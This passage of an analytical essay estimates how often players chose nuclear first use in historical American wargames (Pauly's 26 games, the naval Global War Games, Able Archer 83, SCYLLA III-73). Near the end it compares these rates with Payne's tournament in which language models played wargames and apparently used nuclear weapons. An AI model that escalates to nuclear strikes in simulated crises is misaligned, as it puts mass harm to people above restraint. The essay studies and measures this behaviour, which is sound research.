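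The Soviet side responded by firing intercontinental missiles at the American bases on Guam and Diego Garcia. The American command also released nuclear weapons to Turkey, which promptly used them on the advancing Soviet troops. Both sides then agreed to a nuclear ceasefire, but the conventional war in Turkey went on. One stated aim of the game was to study nuclear escalation, and this may have made the players more willing to escalate, or the umpires less inclined to offer them a way out.

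The next game, in 1982, continued a war that players at the National Defense University had started in another game, Globex-82. The Soviet side used chemical weapons heavily, but neither side used nuclear weapons.

In the 1983 game, the American side sank about half of the Soviet missile submarines, the same provocation that had led to first use in 1979. Soviet bombers also attacked North America with conventional weapons, knocking out two radar sites and damaging a submarine base in Washington State. Both commands discussed using nuclear weapons, but the Soviet side saw no need for them and the American side could not find a use that would help. This is the best evidence of restraint in the series, because the players considered nuclear use and decided against it. Their reasons were practical, as in SIGMA I-64.

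The account of the 1984 game mentions no nuclear explosion, and it surely would have if one had occurred, because it covers about seven weeks of fighting in enough detail to give the number of mines American forces laid. The Soviet side went no further than threatening to place atomic demolition mines (nuclear charges set in the ground) on islands the Americans were planning to invade.

If three of six games involved first use and the order were random, those three would be the earliest only one time in twenty. So something had probably changed by 1982, though it is easy to find a pattern in six games after the fact. The army and air force became full participants that year. Soviet war aims in the 1983 game were the most limited so far, and the front in Europe settled into a stalemate in which neither side was desperate. The college was also becoming interested in long conventional wars,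 and an early nuclear exchange would have spoiled a game about one. The organisers therefore had a motive to discourage nuclear use, although the accounts mention no ruling against it.

In October 1988, The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Naval War College war games* reported that the college's researchers believed players were unwilling to begin a nuclear war. Robert Wood, the dean who oversaw this work, described players who postpone the use of nuclear weapons "indefinitely". This account fits the games from 1982 to 1984 but not the three before them, and the article gives no counts. The researchers also found that conventional wars were hard to start and somebody had to "jump-start" them.

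### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual command post exercise in which headquarters exchange messages without moving troops. In *The 1983 War Scare*, Nate Jones (2013) published a summary by SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Europe, along with American air force reports on the exercise.

The scenario set Blue (NATO) against Orange, a thinly disguised Warsaw Pact. In the script, three days of fighting and chemical attacks by Orange across NATO's entire European command preceded the first day of the exercise. Early on 7 November, NATO's supreme commander asked for political guidance on nuclear weapons. He then requested first use against fixed targets in Orange's satellite countries.

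Blue's strikes did not stop the attack. Late on 9 November the commander asked to use more nuclear weapons, and received approval the following afternoon. Blue carried out the second strikes on the morning of 11 November, and the exercise ended that day, on schedule.

The exercise had to include nuclear strikes because its purpose was to practise the change from conventional to nuclear operations. An American air force telegram of December 1982, sent eleven months before the exercise, discussed what kind of nuclear play it would contain. Before it began, the supreme commander decided to reduce the nuclear exchange between Blue and Orange. The staff who directed the exercise also played the NATO cell that answered the headquarters' messages, although the American Joint Chiefs and the British defence ministry supplied their own small cells.

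An officer in Able Archer who sent a correct release request showed that he knew the procedure, but he could have sent the same message while believing nuclear war was insane. Refusing would have meant failing to do the exercise, and would not have shown how a minister might respond in a real war. Orange's continued advance likewise does not show that limited nuclear strikes fail to stop an enemy, because the planners needed Orange to keep attacking so that the staffs could practise a second release.

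Nate Jones also describes WINTEX-CIMEX 83, held in March 1983, which likewise ended with the approval of NATO's requests to use nuclear weapons. Senior officials who reviewed it complained that Washington had responded slowly and that American nuclear play had caused confusion. NATO's equipment had rejected 251 of the 522 teletype messages that the Pentagon sent to the alliance's headquarters in Belgium. Officials learned useful things from these exercises about whether a nuclear order would get through, but the findings are not evidence of whether a president would give one.

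Counting scripted exercises alongside the Global War Games could inflate the base rate of first use. Three of the six games up to 1984 had first use, or 50%. Adding ten annual exercises that all included a planned nuclear release would raise the rate to 13 out of 16, or 81%, even though players had made no more decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### RAND's computer players

At RAND, the Strategy Assessment Center replaced the players with computer programs. Work began in 1980 with money from the Defense Nuclear Agency and support from Andrew Marshall's Office of Net Assessment. Davis and Winnefeld (1983) explain in *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* that the Defense Department had concluded that analysis of nuclear strategy was too often shallow.

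A program called Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union, and Blue Agent made them for the United States. Scenario Agent handled other countries, including whether they would let a superpower use their bases. Force Agent tracked the armed forces and calculated the results of combat.

The programs Red Agent and Blue Agent chose among war plans that experts had written as branching decisions. Before choosing, each ran a smaller game inside the main one to predict what the other would do. The prediction could be wrong, because each program used its own model of its opponent, and the designers thought such mistakes were crucial to understanding escalation. Analysts could also swap in different versions of each superpower, which they called Ivan 1, Ivan 2 and so on for the Soviet Union, and Sam 1 and Sam 2 for the United States.

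According to the summary of Davis and Winnefeld's report, RAND built these programs because games with human teams were usually slow, undisciplined and impossible to reproduce, and covered only one scenario at a time. The summary does not mention players refusing to start a nuclear war and so leaving its later stages unexplored, although the "vagaries and inconsistencies of human teams" that it hoped to escape could include reluctance to use nuclear weapons. In *New Methods for Strategic Analysis*, Levin and Builder (1982) gave the related reason that machine players would make the reasons for their actions explicit, so that people could debate them.

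The system did not fulfill that hope. By the time RAND had fully developed it, its rules had become too opaque for government users to interpret or control, so they abandoned it as a practical tool for making decisions. Air University's *Exercising Armageddon* cites a 2025 thesis by Andrew Keith for this finding.

An early version of the system simulated a war that began with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia, spread to Europe and ended in an intercontinental nuclear exchange. This does not count as first use by a player. Mobley (1987), an American naval officer, argued in his thesis *Beyond the Black Box* that a true game requires human decisions, and that in a computer model the analyst has fixed the decisions before the model runs.

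Suppose the rules require Blue Agent to use nuclear weapons whenever its front collapses, and an analyst runs 500 scenarios in which the front collapses 400 times. The rate of first use is 80%, but it comes from one rule and the analyst's choice of scenarios. Running the program another thousand times would add no evidence about what a person would do.

### Sorting nuclear use by who decided it

A practical way to sort these events is to find the first nuclear detonation and ask who could have prevented it.

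| Who decided | How to recognise it | Treatment in the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| A player | A team could have refused, and play would have continued | Count the game as one with first use |
| Control | The umpires ordered the detonation, or played the country responsible | Leave the game out |
| A script or program | The detonation was in the plan or followed from coded rules | Leave the event out |

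Games in the second group have to be excluded from both the numerator and the denominator, because once the umpires have set off a nuclear weapon, nobody can know whether the teams would have used one on their own. Games in which Control forbade nuclear use throughout, as it may have done in SIGMA II-64, have to be excluded for the same reason. A game still counts if players had already used a nuclear weapon before Control intervened.

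An older Pentagon game, from late 1973, is a good test of the rule. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SCYLLA III-73 Quick Look* summarises the game, which the organisers designed to create and evaluate options for using nuclear weapons short of a strategic exchange. In the scenario, Soviet troops invaded Iran, the United States had too few conventional forces at hand to save Tehran, and the president ordered his staff to prepare options for tactical nuclear strikes.

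The Blue team then authorised 85 nuclear weapons against Soviet troops and supply lines in Iran. The Red team paused, then resumed its advance with conventional forces. Blue authorised another 118 weapons, and this time Red replied with nuclear strikes on five American carrier groups, on Guam and on Iranian forces. Both sides then moved towards negotiations.

The scenario in SCYLLA III-73 required officials to prepare options, but the decision to fire was Blue's own, made after considering a course that relied more on diplomacy and less on force. It therefore counts as first use by Blue. As in Proud Prophet, though, the game was built to explore nuclear use, which pushed the players towards it. A base rate that includes SCYLLA III-73 should also be given without it, so that readers can see how much the rate depends on such games.

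Uncertain cases need the same treatment. For the Global War Games, the rate is three in six if a player chose the air bursts off Japan in 1980, and two in five if the script included them. Both figures assume that players also made the decisions in 1979 and 1981, which is likely, judging by the accounts, but not certain.

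## Pauly's count of 26 games, 1958 to 1972

Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, studied 26 American wargames played between 1958 and 1972 to find out why officials held back from using nuclear weapons. In a 2023 podcast interview with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, Pauly said that players used nuclear weapons in two of the games, both from a series called BETA.

Two of the 26 games, about 8%, included nuclear use. The 26 were the games Pauly thought offered a strong test of theories about nuclear restraint. He found no nuclear use in the other games he looked at, so the share across all the games he surveyed must be lower, but he did not say how many there were.

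### How he found the games

As a graduate student at MIT, Pauly learned about the university's games from his coursework, historical posters on a wall and the archivists. He began with the MIT archives, moved on to presidential archives and worked out which papers he would have to request under the Freedom of Information Act.

Very few games had a folder of their own, because archives usually arrange papers by the office that produced or received them. Pauly pieced the games together from invitations, replies and players' later notes on what they had learned. The best source was the Joint War Games Agency's report after a game, especially when a stenographer's transcript of the critique had also survived. Some transcripts break off before the end.

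This method finds only games that left good records, which could skew the count in either direction. Games that ended in nuclear war may have left more records because people remembered them, or fewer in the open archives because they were more sensitive.

Pauly calls the players "strategic elites", meaning people a president might have asked for advice about nuclear weapons. They included national security advisers and their deputies and, by Schelling's account, people up to cabinet level. But the transcripts leave out the speakers' names. Pauly could establish that Carl Kaysen, one of Kennedy's national security aides, was in the room for one discussion, but not which remarks were his.

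It is difficult to know how many separate judgments the 26 games contain. Bundy and McNaughton each played in more than one game, and a few cautious regulars could account for much of the restraint. One person could also dominate a team. At the end of an MIT file, Pauly found a note in which a research assistant wrote that it would be no exaggeration to call Walt Rostow the Blue team. Without the note, Blue's moves in that game would look like a group's judgment. One person may have dominated teams in other games without anyone recording it.

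The opponents included countries with nuclear weapons, such as the Soviet Union in the Berlin games, and countries without them, such as North Vietnam in the SIGMA games. Ludvik, whose review is the main published criticism of the study, does not say how many of the 26 games involved each kind of opponent.

The period matters too. SCYLLA III-73, in which Blue used nuclear weapons first, took place the year after Pauly's records end.

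### The BETA games

The Hoover Institution's catalogue entry for the *SIGMA II-67 and BETA I Game Report* describes BETA I-67 and BETA II-67 as two senior-level games that ran at the same time in the Pentagon from 20 April to 16 May 1967. They explored what would happen if the United States and the Soviet Union deployed new strategic weapons, above all ballistic missile defences.

Pauly described one of the two BETA games to the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, without saying which one. Soviet forces (Red) moved to take West Berlin, and NATO (Blue) decided to fight its way to the city through East Germany, at first using only conventional forces. When Red pinned down a couple of its divisions, Blue fired tactical nuclear weapons to keep the advance along the autobahn going. Red replied, and a nuclear war began on the battlefield.

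Later Blue fired nuclear weapons from submarines in the Atlantic. Blue considered the submarines part of the battle in Europe because their job was to support this kind of fight, but Control thought the weapons had come from outside the theatre of war. Much earlier, Red had given Control a contingency plan to launch a counterforce attack, one aimed at military targets, on the continental United States if Blue used nuclear weapons from outside the theatre. Control carried out the plan, Blue retaliated, and the game ended in global nuclear war.

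This was tactical first use by Blue, and the game counts even though the strategic exchange that followed was largely Control's doing.

The players objected afterwards that Control should have given them another chance to decide whether they wanted a strategic war. Red said that its plan had been a bluff. Pauly tends to believe them, though he accepts that they said so only in retrospect, and players whose game had just ended in strategic war had every reason to say it. Blue may also never have heard of the threat, in which case it could not have deterred Blue. So the game is good evidence that Blue would use nuclear weapons to rescue a failing attack, but poor evidence that either team would have chosen to attack the other's homeland.

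Players in Schelling's Berlin games seldom faced a losing battle, but the BETA game covers that case. In it, NATO was already fighting for Berlin and doing badly, and Blue did use nuclear weapons.

Pauly did not describe the second case of nuclear use, so the side that fired first and the type of weapon remain unknown. His reference to "the beta series" suggests that the two cases were BETA I and BETA II, but the open files do not settle the matter. The Johnson Library has a 54-page Joint Chiefs of Staff folder, *JCS -- BETA War Games‑SM Keeny* (1967), and has withheld some material on national security grounds. The folder's subject headings include guided missiles, arms control and Germany, which fits the game Pauly described, but the catalogue record does not cover what happened in play.

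If the two cases were the twin games of 1967, all the nuclear use in Pauly's sample happened within the same four weeks, in games on the same subject, and the other 24 games had none. The two games may have shared a scenario or some of the organisers' assumptions, which would make them closer to one piece of evidence than two. The subject may also have encouraged nuclear use, since players learn little about missile defences unless someone fires missiles.

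### Why so few?

Pauly was surprised that more teams did not fire a nuclear weapon just to see what would happen, since they were only playing in the basement of the Pentagon. One participant remarked that if you lose a wargame "it's not for keeps".

Part of the explanation may be that Schelling and Bloomfield designed games to keep players from knowing when a game would end. If everyone knows that the third round is the last, a team can use nuclear weapons in that round without facing a response. Hiding the end reduces this incentive but probably doesn't remove it, because an official who had set aside three days could guess roughly when the game would finish.

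They also gave players more diplomatic options than a military game would, and let them move forces just to show resolve. *Politically unthinkable* (2024), an article on nuclear strategy, asks why nuclear weapons are used in scenarios but have not been used in practice since 1945, and argues that scenarios should include the political difficulty of crossing the nuclear threshold. Pauly's sample fits that argument fairly well, because most of its games were about politics and most stayed conventional. But BETA was also a political-military series, so a political design does not guarantee restraint.

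Some players were more willing than others to use nuclear weapons. During the critique of a Vietnam game, one of them asked why the United States did not use a single nuclear weapon. He argued that the Japanese had needed a reason to quit in 1945 and that a bomb might give the Vietnamese one. The stenographer recorded that the room laughed. Pauly guesses that the speaker was General Curtis LeMay, who took part in a game around that time. Nobody seems to have supported the speaker, but a team of people like him might have produced a different result.

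### Five reasons for holding back

Pauly's main subject was the explanations that players gave. He borrowed the approach from Nina Tannenwald, whose book The Nuclear Taboo (2007) looked for "taboo talk" in the records of real decisions. Pauly searched the game records for five kinds of talk, one for each explanation of restraint in the existing scholarship, and put the passages and his coding in an online appendix. Ludvik reports the totals:

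| Reason | What a player would be saying | Games in which it appears | Games in which it is the only reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy would retaliate | 12 | 5 |
| Practicality | Nuclear weapons are not needed here, or conventional ones would work better | 9 | 1 |
| Reputation | Others would condemn the country, or the person, responsible | 8 | 0 |
| Ethics | It would be wrong | 3 | 0 |
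| Precedent | Others would find it easier to use nuclear weapons later | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that in the BETA game Blue had known about Red's contingency plan and a Blue player had said, "We must keep the submarines out of this, or they will attack the United States." That would be deterrence talk, the first category. If the player had said instead that the army could reach Berlin without the submarines, that would be practicality talk.

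The reputation category covers both national and personal reputation. Pauly told the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab that players did not want the United States to be known as the country that turned to nuclear weapons, and did not want to be known themselves as the person who had brought up the option. The category therefore does not separate concern about American standing abroad from a wish to avoid embarrassment in front of colleagues.

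The totals count the games in which each reason appears, so a passing remark by one player can count as much as an argument that persuaded a whole team. One game can also count toward several totals, which add up to 33 mentions. Six games have only one reason each, which leaves 27 mentions among games with at least two. Practicality and reputation each appear in eight of those games, so there must be at least eight of them, and there can be at most 13 because each has at least two mentions. Between 14 and 19 of the 26 games therefore contain a reason that Pauly classified, and between 7 and 12 contain none.

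Even if both games with nuclear use are in that last group, at least five games stayed conventional with no explanation that can be classified. In some, the explanation may be lost or ambiguous. In others, as probably in POLEX I, nobody may have thought of using nuclear weapons.

### EPSILON 72 and Ludvik's objections

Ludvik admires the study but thinks readers need to know the situations the players faced to judge how much its findings mean. The two most common reasons for restraint, deterrence and practicality, both depend heavily on whether a side is already winning without nuclear weapons and whether its enemy could retaliate with them. The article does not describe the scenarios, and the appendix gives most of them only a few words.

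He also found roughly a quarter of the coding decisions debatable, though not necessarily wrong. He objects that the article explains too briefly what counts as evidence for each reason.

His fullest example is EPSILON 72, which shares a name with the Berlin game EPSILON I-62 that *Reflections on the JCS-ISA Cold War Games of 1962* summarises. In the passage he quotes, a player reporting on a team's discussion says that no member, military or civilian, saw "any real role for nuclear weapons in the limited action" they faced. The player also describes "grave uncertainty" about whether political leaders would use nuclear weapons even in a larger war, and connects it with doubts about escalation and about whether the weapons would be of any use in the end. Nobody on the team would say that the conflict would not escalate, or that the United States would still achieve worthwhile political goals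 if it did.

Pauly coded the passage as deterrence. Ludvik thinks coding it as both deterrence and practicality might have been better, because the passage's first point is that there was no use for nuclear weapons.

The case for practicality is stronger than Ludvik makes it. Only the remark about having no role concerns the fighting in the game. The worries about escalation concern a bigger war that the team was not fighting. Practicality therefore better explains why this team did not use nuclear weapons in this game, though deterrence is a good guess at what would have stopped it in another. The deterrence in the passage is also rather loose, because the player talks about escalation, which either side can cause, while Pauly's rule, as Ludvik reports it, was fear of retaliation.

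The uncertainty about political leaders does not fit neatly into any of the five categories, because the player predicts that leaders would hesitate but does not say why. They might fear Soviet missiles or bad publicity, or they might have moral objections.

Such choices can change the order of the two leading reasons, deterrence and practicality. Ludvik's other example is the DETEX passage, which he would plausibly count as practicality. If both games gained a practicality code that they did not already have, practicality would rise from nine games to eleven, against twelve for deterrence. If EPSILON 72 also lost its deterrence code, the two reasons would be tied. Ethics is much further behind, and neither of Ludvik's examples suggests that Pauly mistook a moral argument for something else.

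Ludvik's second objection is about causes. Pauly allowed that each reason might prevent nuclear use by itself or in combination with others. Showing that a reason is enough by itself requires games in which it appears alone. Deterrence appears alone in five games and practicality in one, SIGMA I-64, but reputation, ethics and precedent never do. Those three may prevent nuclear use only in combination with other reasons.

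This is a fair limit on what the totals prove, but, as with SIGMA I-64, a reason that appears alone may just be the only one a player stated. A better test would check whether the same reasons came up in the BETA games, which Ludvik's review does not mention. If Blue's players talked about retaliation in those games and used nuclear weapons anyway, then fear of retaliation was not enough to stop them, however often it appears in the games that stayed conventional.

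Pauly does not seem to have published a reply. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, noted that scholars had little guidance on how to use the method, but their article is about using wargames in research generally, including archival ones. In the 2023 interview, Pauly said that work like his needs plenty of caveats about what the archives lack. He also pointed listeners to the site where he has put all his copies of the game reports. This partly answers the complaint about thin scenarios, since anyone who doubts a coding can read the report.

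### Does silence about morality count against a taboo?

The article *Nuclear Shibboleths* describes two rival explanations in earlier scholarship for why states have not used nuclear weapons: moral constraint and fear of nuclear retribution. Pauly's games looked like a good way to choose between them because the players had to explain themselves to each other.

While still a doctoral student, Pauly presented the research at a Belfer Center seminar titled *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, on whether a norm against nuclear use existed among policymakers. Surveys had already raised doubts about such a norm among the American public, but according to the announcement, the public does not make decisions about nuclear use. The published article has a more neutral title, which refers to "sources of nuclear restraint".

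Players gave ethical reasons in only three of the 26 games, according to Ludvik, who later writes of two references without explaining the difference. He considers the rarity of such reasons one of the study's solid findings. If officials had absorbed a nuclear taboo, he argues, they would have expressed it clearly when they discussed using the weapons, and they hardly ever did.

Pauly, however, told the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab that the lack of ethical discussion does not mean players had no ethical concerns. A person who finds nuclear weapons morally repugnant but has to persuade a hard-nosed Pentagon audience may argue that the weapons are unnecessary.

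RAND's strategists also avoided moral language. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, many of them had fled or lived through the horrors of the Second World War, and few were cavalier about nuclear war. Their example makes it easier to believe that the players in Pauly's games had unspoken moral feelings, but it does not show that they did, or that such feelings affected their decisions.

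The transcripts would look nearly the same whether players followed an unspoken norm or had no norm at all. Pauly's files might help distinguish the two. If players hid their moral views because of the audience, they should have been more open at MIT, where many of the participants were academics, than in the basement of the Pentagon. Knowing where the three games with ethical talk took place would help, but Ludvik does not name the games. Diaries or private letters from the same officials would be better evidence.

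The answer also depends on how strong a taboo is supposed to be. These records are hard to reconcile with a taboo that makes nuclear use unthinkable. The Blue team in the BETA game used nuclear weapons, and players in nine games discussed whether they were needed. People do not usually assess the usefulness of something they cannot imagine doing. The records could still be consistent with a weaker norm that makes officials reluctant to use nuclear weapons and raises the standard of proof for anyone who wants to.

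Concern about reputation, which appears in eight games, is probably the best evidence for that weaker norm. Players would have little reason to worry about being known for suggesting a nuclear strike unless they thought other people disapproved of nuclear strikes. The worried players need not have disapproved themselves, but someone else had to, whether colleagues, allies or the public, and their reasons may have been moral. Pauly's categories count this concern as reputation rather than ethics, so a norm that worked through fear of other people's opinion would leave the ethics column almost empty.

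The group may also have laughed at the player who proposed one bomb to let him know that he had gone too far. They could equally have laughed because they thought the idea was militarily silly, or because they had heard it from him before.

Together, the records count against a strong taboo among these officials but are compatible with a weaker norm. Ludvik's conclusion that most policymakers hardly shared a taboo is reasonable if it means a strong taboo, but the silence in the records is not enough evidence to rule out a weaker norm.

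### Were officials more cautious than other people?

According to Ludvik, Pauly shows that the officials were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s. Ludvik doesn't say how many games the students played or in how many they used nuclear weapons, so readers can't tell from this account how large the difference was or whether chance might explain it.

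Pauly put the point more cautiously in 2023, saying that he had few examples of games with players from outside the policy elite. He described one that the Pentagon organised for business leaders and representatives of the entertainment industry, including the cartoonist Milton Caniff. According to the report on the game, the hosts were surprised at how ready their guests were to use nuclear weapons. Pauly considers this only suggestive.

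Pauly found nuclear use only in the BETA series, so unless this game was outside his survey, the executives apparently talked about nuclear weapons more freely than officials did but still did not use them. If so, the difference in attitude did not affect whether nuclear weapons were used, which is the outcome a base rate measures.

Several things could explain a difference between officials and everyone else. Officials knew more about the weapons' effects and the war plans. They also had careers to protect and would meet the other players again at work, while a student or a cartoonist could propose a nuclear strike without consequences. This professional risk fits the personal side of reputation in Pauly's count, and it would make officials appear more restrained in a game than they were in their private opinions.

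Ludvik concludes that surveys of the public should not stand in for the views of decision-makers. The two groups also seem to give different reasons for their views. In survey experiments published in 2013, Americans were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when the weapons had a clear military advantage over conventional ones, and those who still objected seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent. The officials in Pauly's games also cared whether the weapons would work, but he found the argument about precedent in only one game.

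## What base rate the record supports

The base rate is the share of eligible games that had first use. Pauly's sample is the best place to start, because he set out to collect a whole class of games and not just the memorable ones. Two of its 26 eligible games had first use, a rate of 7.7%.

### How much 26 games can establish

Suppose, for illustration, that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in any of the 26 games. If every game carried the same chance p of first use, the probability of that result would be (1 − p)^26, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/26), or about 11%. Even that result would therefore be compatible with a true rate of one in ten.

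The actual count is two, for which the same one-sided calculation gives an upper bound of 22%. The usual two-sided 95% interval runs from about 1% to 25%. If the true rate were 25%, a set of 26 games would contain two or fewer with first use only 2.5% of the time, and if it were just under 1%, a set would contain two or more equally rarely. Pauly's games therefore make a rate of one in two very unlikely for games of this kind, but they are consistent with both one in fifty and one in five.

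These calculations assume that the games were independent and had the same chance of first use, and neither assumption holds. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) points out that in collections of games like Pauly's, organisers almost never repeated a game with the same scenario and starting conditions, which rules out valid tests of statistical significance. The intervals here reflect only the uncertainty from the small number of games, so the real uncertainty is larger.

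### Taking games out and putting them in

Scripted exercises distort the count more than anything else. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, counts nine American nuclear exercises between 1961 and 1970. If each of them simulated at least one nuclear strike, adding all nine to Pauly's sample would raise the rate from 2 in 26 (8%) to 11 in 35 (31%). The plans for such exercises often mentioned sending the other side a deterrent message, which is a reason to simulate a strike whatever the participants think about using nuclear weapons.

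Removing games in which nuclear use was not a real option raises the rate less. The doubtful cases are POLEX I and, if Pauly's sample includes them, the four SIGMA games of 1966 and 1967. Removing all five leaves 2 in 21, or just under 10%.

A stricter test would keep only the games in which players gave a reason for restraint that Pauly could classify, plus the two with nuclear use. That would leave 14 to 21 games and put the rate of nuclear use between 10% and 14%.

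This test is seriously flawed, though, because it would exclude any game in which a nuclear taboo kept the subject from coming up at all. It could also exclude DETEX, a game that tested restraint well, because Pauly coded its key passage as ambiguous.

The rate is much more sensitive to small changes in k than in N. Dropping one game without first use raises it from 7.7% to 8.0%, while dropping one game with first use lowers it to 4% (1 in 25), with an interval from 0.1% to 20%. The case of nuclear use that Pauly did not describe is therefore the weakest point in the estimate. If Control ordered the first detonation in that game, the game drops out of both k and N, and the rate falls to 4%. Counting the twin BETA games of 1967 as a single piece of evidence has the same effect if both cases came from them.

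Adding Proud Prophet gives 3 in 27, or 11%, with an interval from 2% to 29%. Adding SCYLLA III-73 as well gives 4 in 28, or 14%. But adding games because they ended in nuclear use inflates the rate. A fair count would include every free-play game of the 1970s and 1980s, whatever the outcome, which would require a search like Pauly's for the years after 1972.

The Global War Games come closer to a fair sample, because they enter the count as a series. Three of the six games from 1979 to 1984 had first use, which gives an interval from 12% to 88%. Leaving out the doubtful 1980 game gives 2 in 5, with an interval from 5% to 85%. The four games from 1985 to 1988 are missing. The rate for the whole decade would be 3 in 10 if none of them had first use and 7 in 10 if all of them did. The naval college's researchers believed by 1988 that players put off nuclear use indefinitely, which makes the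 lower figure more likely.

The gap between 8% in Pauly's sample and 50% in the naval series is probably not just chance. If all 32 games had shared one underlying rate, three or more of the five cases of first use would have fallen in the six naval games only about 3% of the time. (This is a rough guide, for the reason Letchford and colleagues give, and it compares two groups chosen after the results were known.)

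The games' results may reflect their purposes. *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming* (2017) distinguishes games that test escalation from games about responding to a crisis. A crisis game gives players opposing interests, but its designer need not explore how the crisis could get worse. An escalation game may skip the diplomacy and start at a higher level of tension. The naval games began with a superpower war or soon reached one, while Berlin players could spend a whole game avoiding one.

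Combining all the games would hide this difference. Pauly's games, SCYLLA III-73, Proud Prophet and the six naval games together give a rate of 7 in 34, or 21%, with an interval from 9% to 38%. That rate depends mainly on how many games of each type happened to be available, which the interval does not account for.

### Games, teams and moves

The rate of first use is lower per team than per game. If each of Pauly's 26 games had exactly two teams that could fire, which is a simplification, two of the 52 teams fired first, or 4%. Red fired back in the BETA game Pauly described, so at least three of the 52 teams fired at some point, or 6%. The figure is 8% if both sides also fired in the other game in which a team fired first.

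In two-sided games, the share of games with any nuclear use ranges from the team rate (the share of teams that use nuclear weapons), if the other side always replies with nuclear weapons, to twice that rate, if it never does. Payne reports nuclear use separately for each language model. This is a team rate that includes replies, so it needs converting to a share of games before anyone compares it with 2 in 26.

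Length matters as well, because every extra move gives the players another chance to fire. If the chance of first use is a constant h in each move, the chance that it happens at some point in n moves is:

1 − (1 − h)^n

Take a rate of 10% for a game of three moves. Then (1 − h)^3 = 0.9, and h is about 3.5%. Payne's 21 games ran to 329 turns, an average of 15.7. Over 15.7 moves, the same h gives a chance of about 42%. Using Pauly's actual count, and allowing for games of different lengths, gives a wide range:

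| Rate per human game | Moves per human game | Chance per move | Chance over 15.7 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, a round figure | 3 | 3.5% | 42% |
| 7.7%, Pauly's count | 3 | 2.6% | 34% |
| 7.7%, Pauly's count | 6 | 1.3% | 19% |
| 1%, bottom of the interval | 3 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 25%, top of the interval | 3 | 9.2% | 78% |

A fairly low rate of nuclear use in short games could become a high one in long games, even if the players were no more willing to use nuclear weapons. This is a rough check because a move in a Pentagon game and a model's turn are very different units.

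Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning across the tournament, or about 1,200 words per model per turn. He notes that the recorded deliberations of Kennedy's advisers in the Cuban missile crisis came to 260,000 words over 43 hours. At that pace, officials would take 12 minutes to speak 1,200 words and about three hours to match one model's reasoning for an entire game. A Pentagon team might have spent three hours on a single move. If games should be compared by amount of deliberation, a whole model game corresponds to about one human move, and the comparable chance is closer to 3% than to 34%.

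It is unclear whether to convert by moves or by words. The number of moves shows how many opportunities a team had to fire, while the number of words is a crude measure of how much thought went into each one. A longer discussion gives a team more time to decide against a nuclear strike, but also more time for someone to propose one.

The chance per move was surely not constant either. POLEX II turned violent only in its fourth move, and Blue in Proud Prophet fired only when its front began to break. If the danger grows during a crisis, the formula underestimates it for long games.

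Differences between scenarios have the opposite effect. Suppose one scenario in ten always leads to nuclear use within three moves and the other nine never lead to it. The rate is 10% after three moves and still 10% after 15.7, because the games that last that long are the safe ones. Pauly's sample included both arguments about Poland and a losing battle on the road to Berlin, so this effect could be large.

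### Which way the biases run

Declassifiers mainly withhold facts about weapons, and games in which players use nuclear weapons produce more of those facts. The archives have withheld parts of the BETA folder and the Proud Prophet report, while the files of several SIGMA games are fairly complete. This is only a handful of files, but it suggests that games with nuclear use are harder to find in the open archives. If so, the rate of nuclear use in those archives would be lower than the rate across all the games.

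If a file on a game with first use was half as likely to become available as a file on a game without it, Pauly's two cases stand for four, and the corrected rate is 4 in 28, or 14%. If it was twice as likely, because people remembered the game and requested the file, the two cases stand for one, and the corrected rate is 1 in 25, or 4%.

The games that people write about plainly bias the estimated rate of nuclear use upward. People were still writing about Proud Prophet four decades later, but nobody writes blog posts about EPSILON 72. *Nuclear War Games* (2024), on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, for example, describes how strikingly angry Proud Prophet's players had become.

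Pauly's preference for games that tested restraint well also raises the rate. If he looked at 40 games in all, the same two cases of nuclear use would give a rate of 5%. But some of the games he left out may have had no live nuclear option, and those should not be counted.

The umpires, known as Control, probably raised the rate of nuclear use, at least compared with a crisis that nobody is managing. At MIT, at RAND and in the Berlin games, they tried to worsen the crisis when the teams were careful. But Control also ruled out nuclear use for part of SIGMA II-64, so it did not always push teams toward using nuclear weapons.

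Ending games early lowers the recorded rate of nuclear use. A game that stops after three days without a detonation counts as restraint, even if a fourth day would have brought one, as might have happened in SIGMA II-64. If one more session had led to nuclear use in three of Pauly's 24 games without it, the rate would have been 5 in 26, or 19%.

Repeat players mostly widen the interval. At MIT, 26 of the 148 senior participants played more than once, and they filled 65 of the 187 places, or about a third. The Pentagon games had regulars too. If the overlap means that 26 games carry only as much information as 13 independent ones, the rate stays at 7.7% but the interval widens to between 0.2% and 36%. The rate may also be biased downward if organisers preferred to invite back people who had played sensibly. MIT re-invited 36 of the 130 people who could have been asked again, but Barringer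 and Whaley do not say why those people were chosen.

Organisers almost never replayed a scenario, so it is impossible to separate the effect of a dangerous scenario from that of an aggressive team. Another team in Blue's position in the BETA game might not have fired. Former players raised this problem in 1965, when they told Barringer and Whaley that research would need standardised umpiring and many replays of the same problem. Twenty-five years later, *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, a RAND report (Niblack and Kanter, 1990), still described the ability to change one variable and rerun a game as untypical of political-military games. The lack of replays does not obviously bias the rate up or down, but it means that 7.7% is an average over the crises that organisers found interesting between 1958 and 1972, and other crises would have produced a different average.

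The players were almost all American, including those on the Red teams. Of the six cases where the side that fired first is known, Blue fired first in four (one BETA game, SCYLLA III-73, the 1981 naval game and Proud Prophet) and Red in two (the naval games of 1979 and 1980). Blue's decisions are better evidence than Red's, but only about Americans. There is little reason to trust American players' imitation of Soviet decisions, because the Institute for Defense Analyses found that the two superpowers misjudged each other's capabilities and intentions despite watching each other's nuclear exercises.

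The net effect of these biases is unclear. Early endings and withheld files probably make Pauly's rate too low, while Control's interventions and Pauly's choice of demanding games probably make it too high as a guide to crises in general.

### A range for each kind of game

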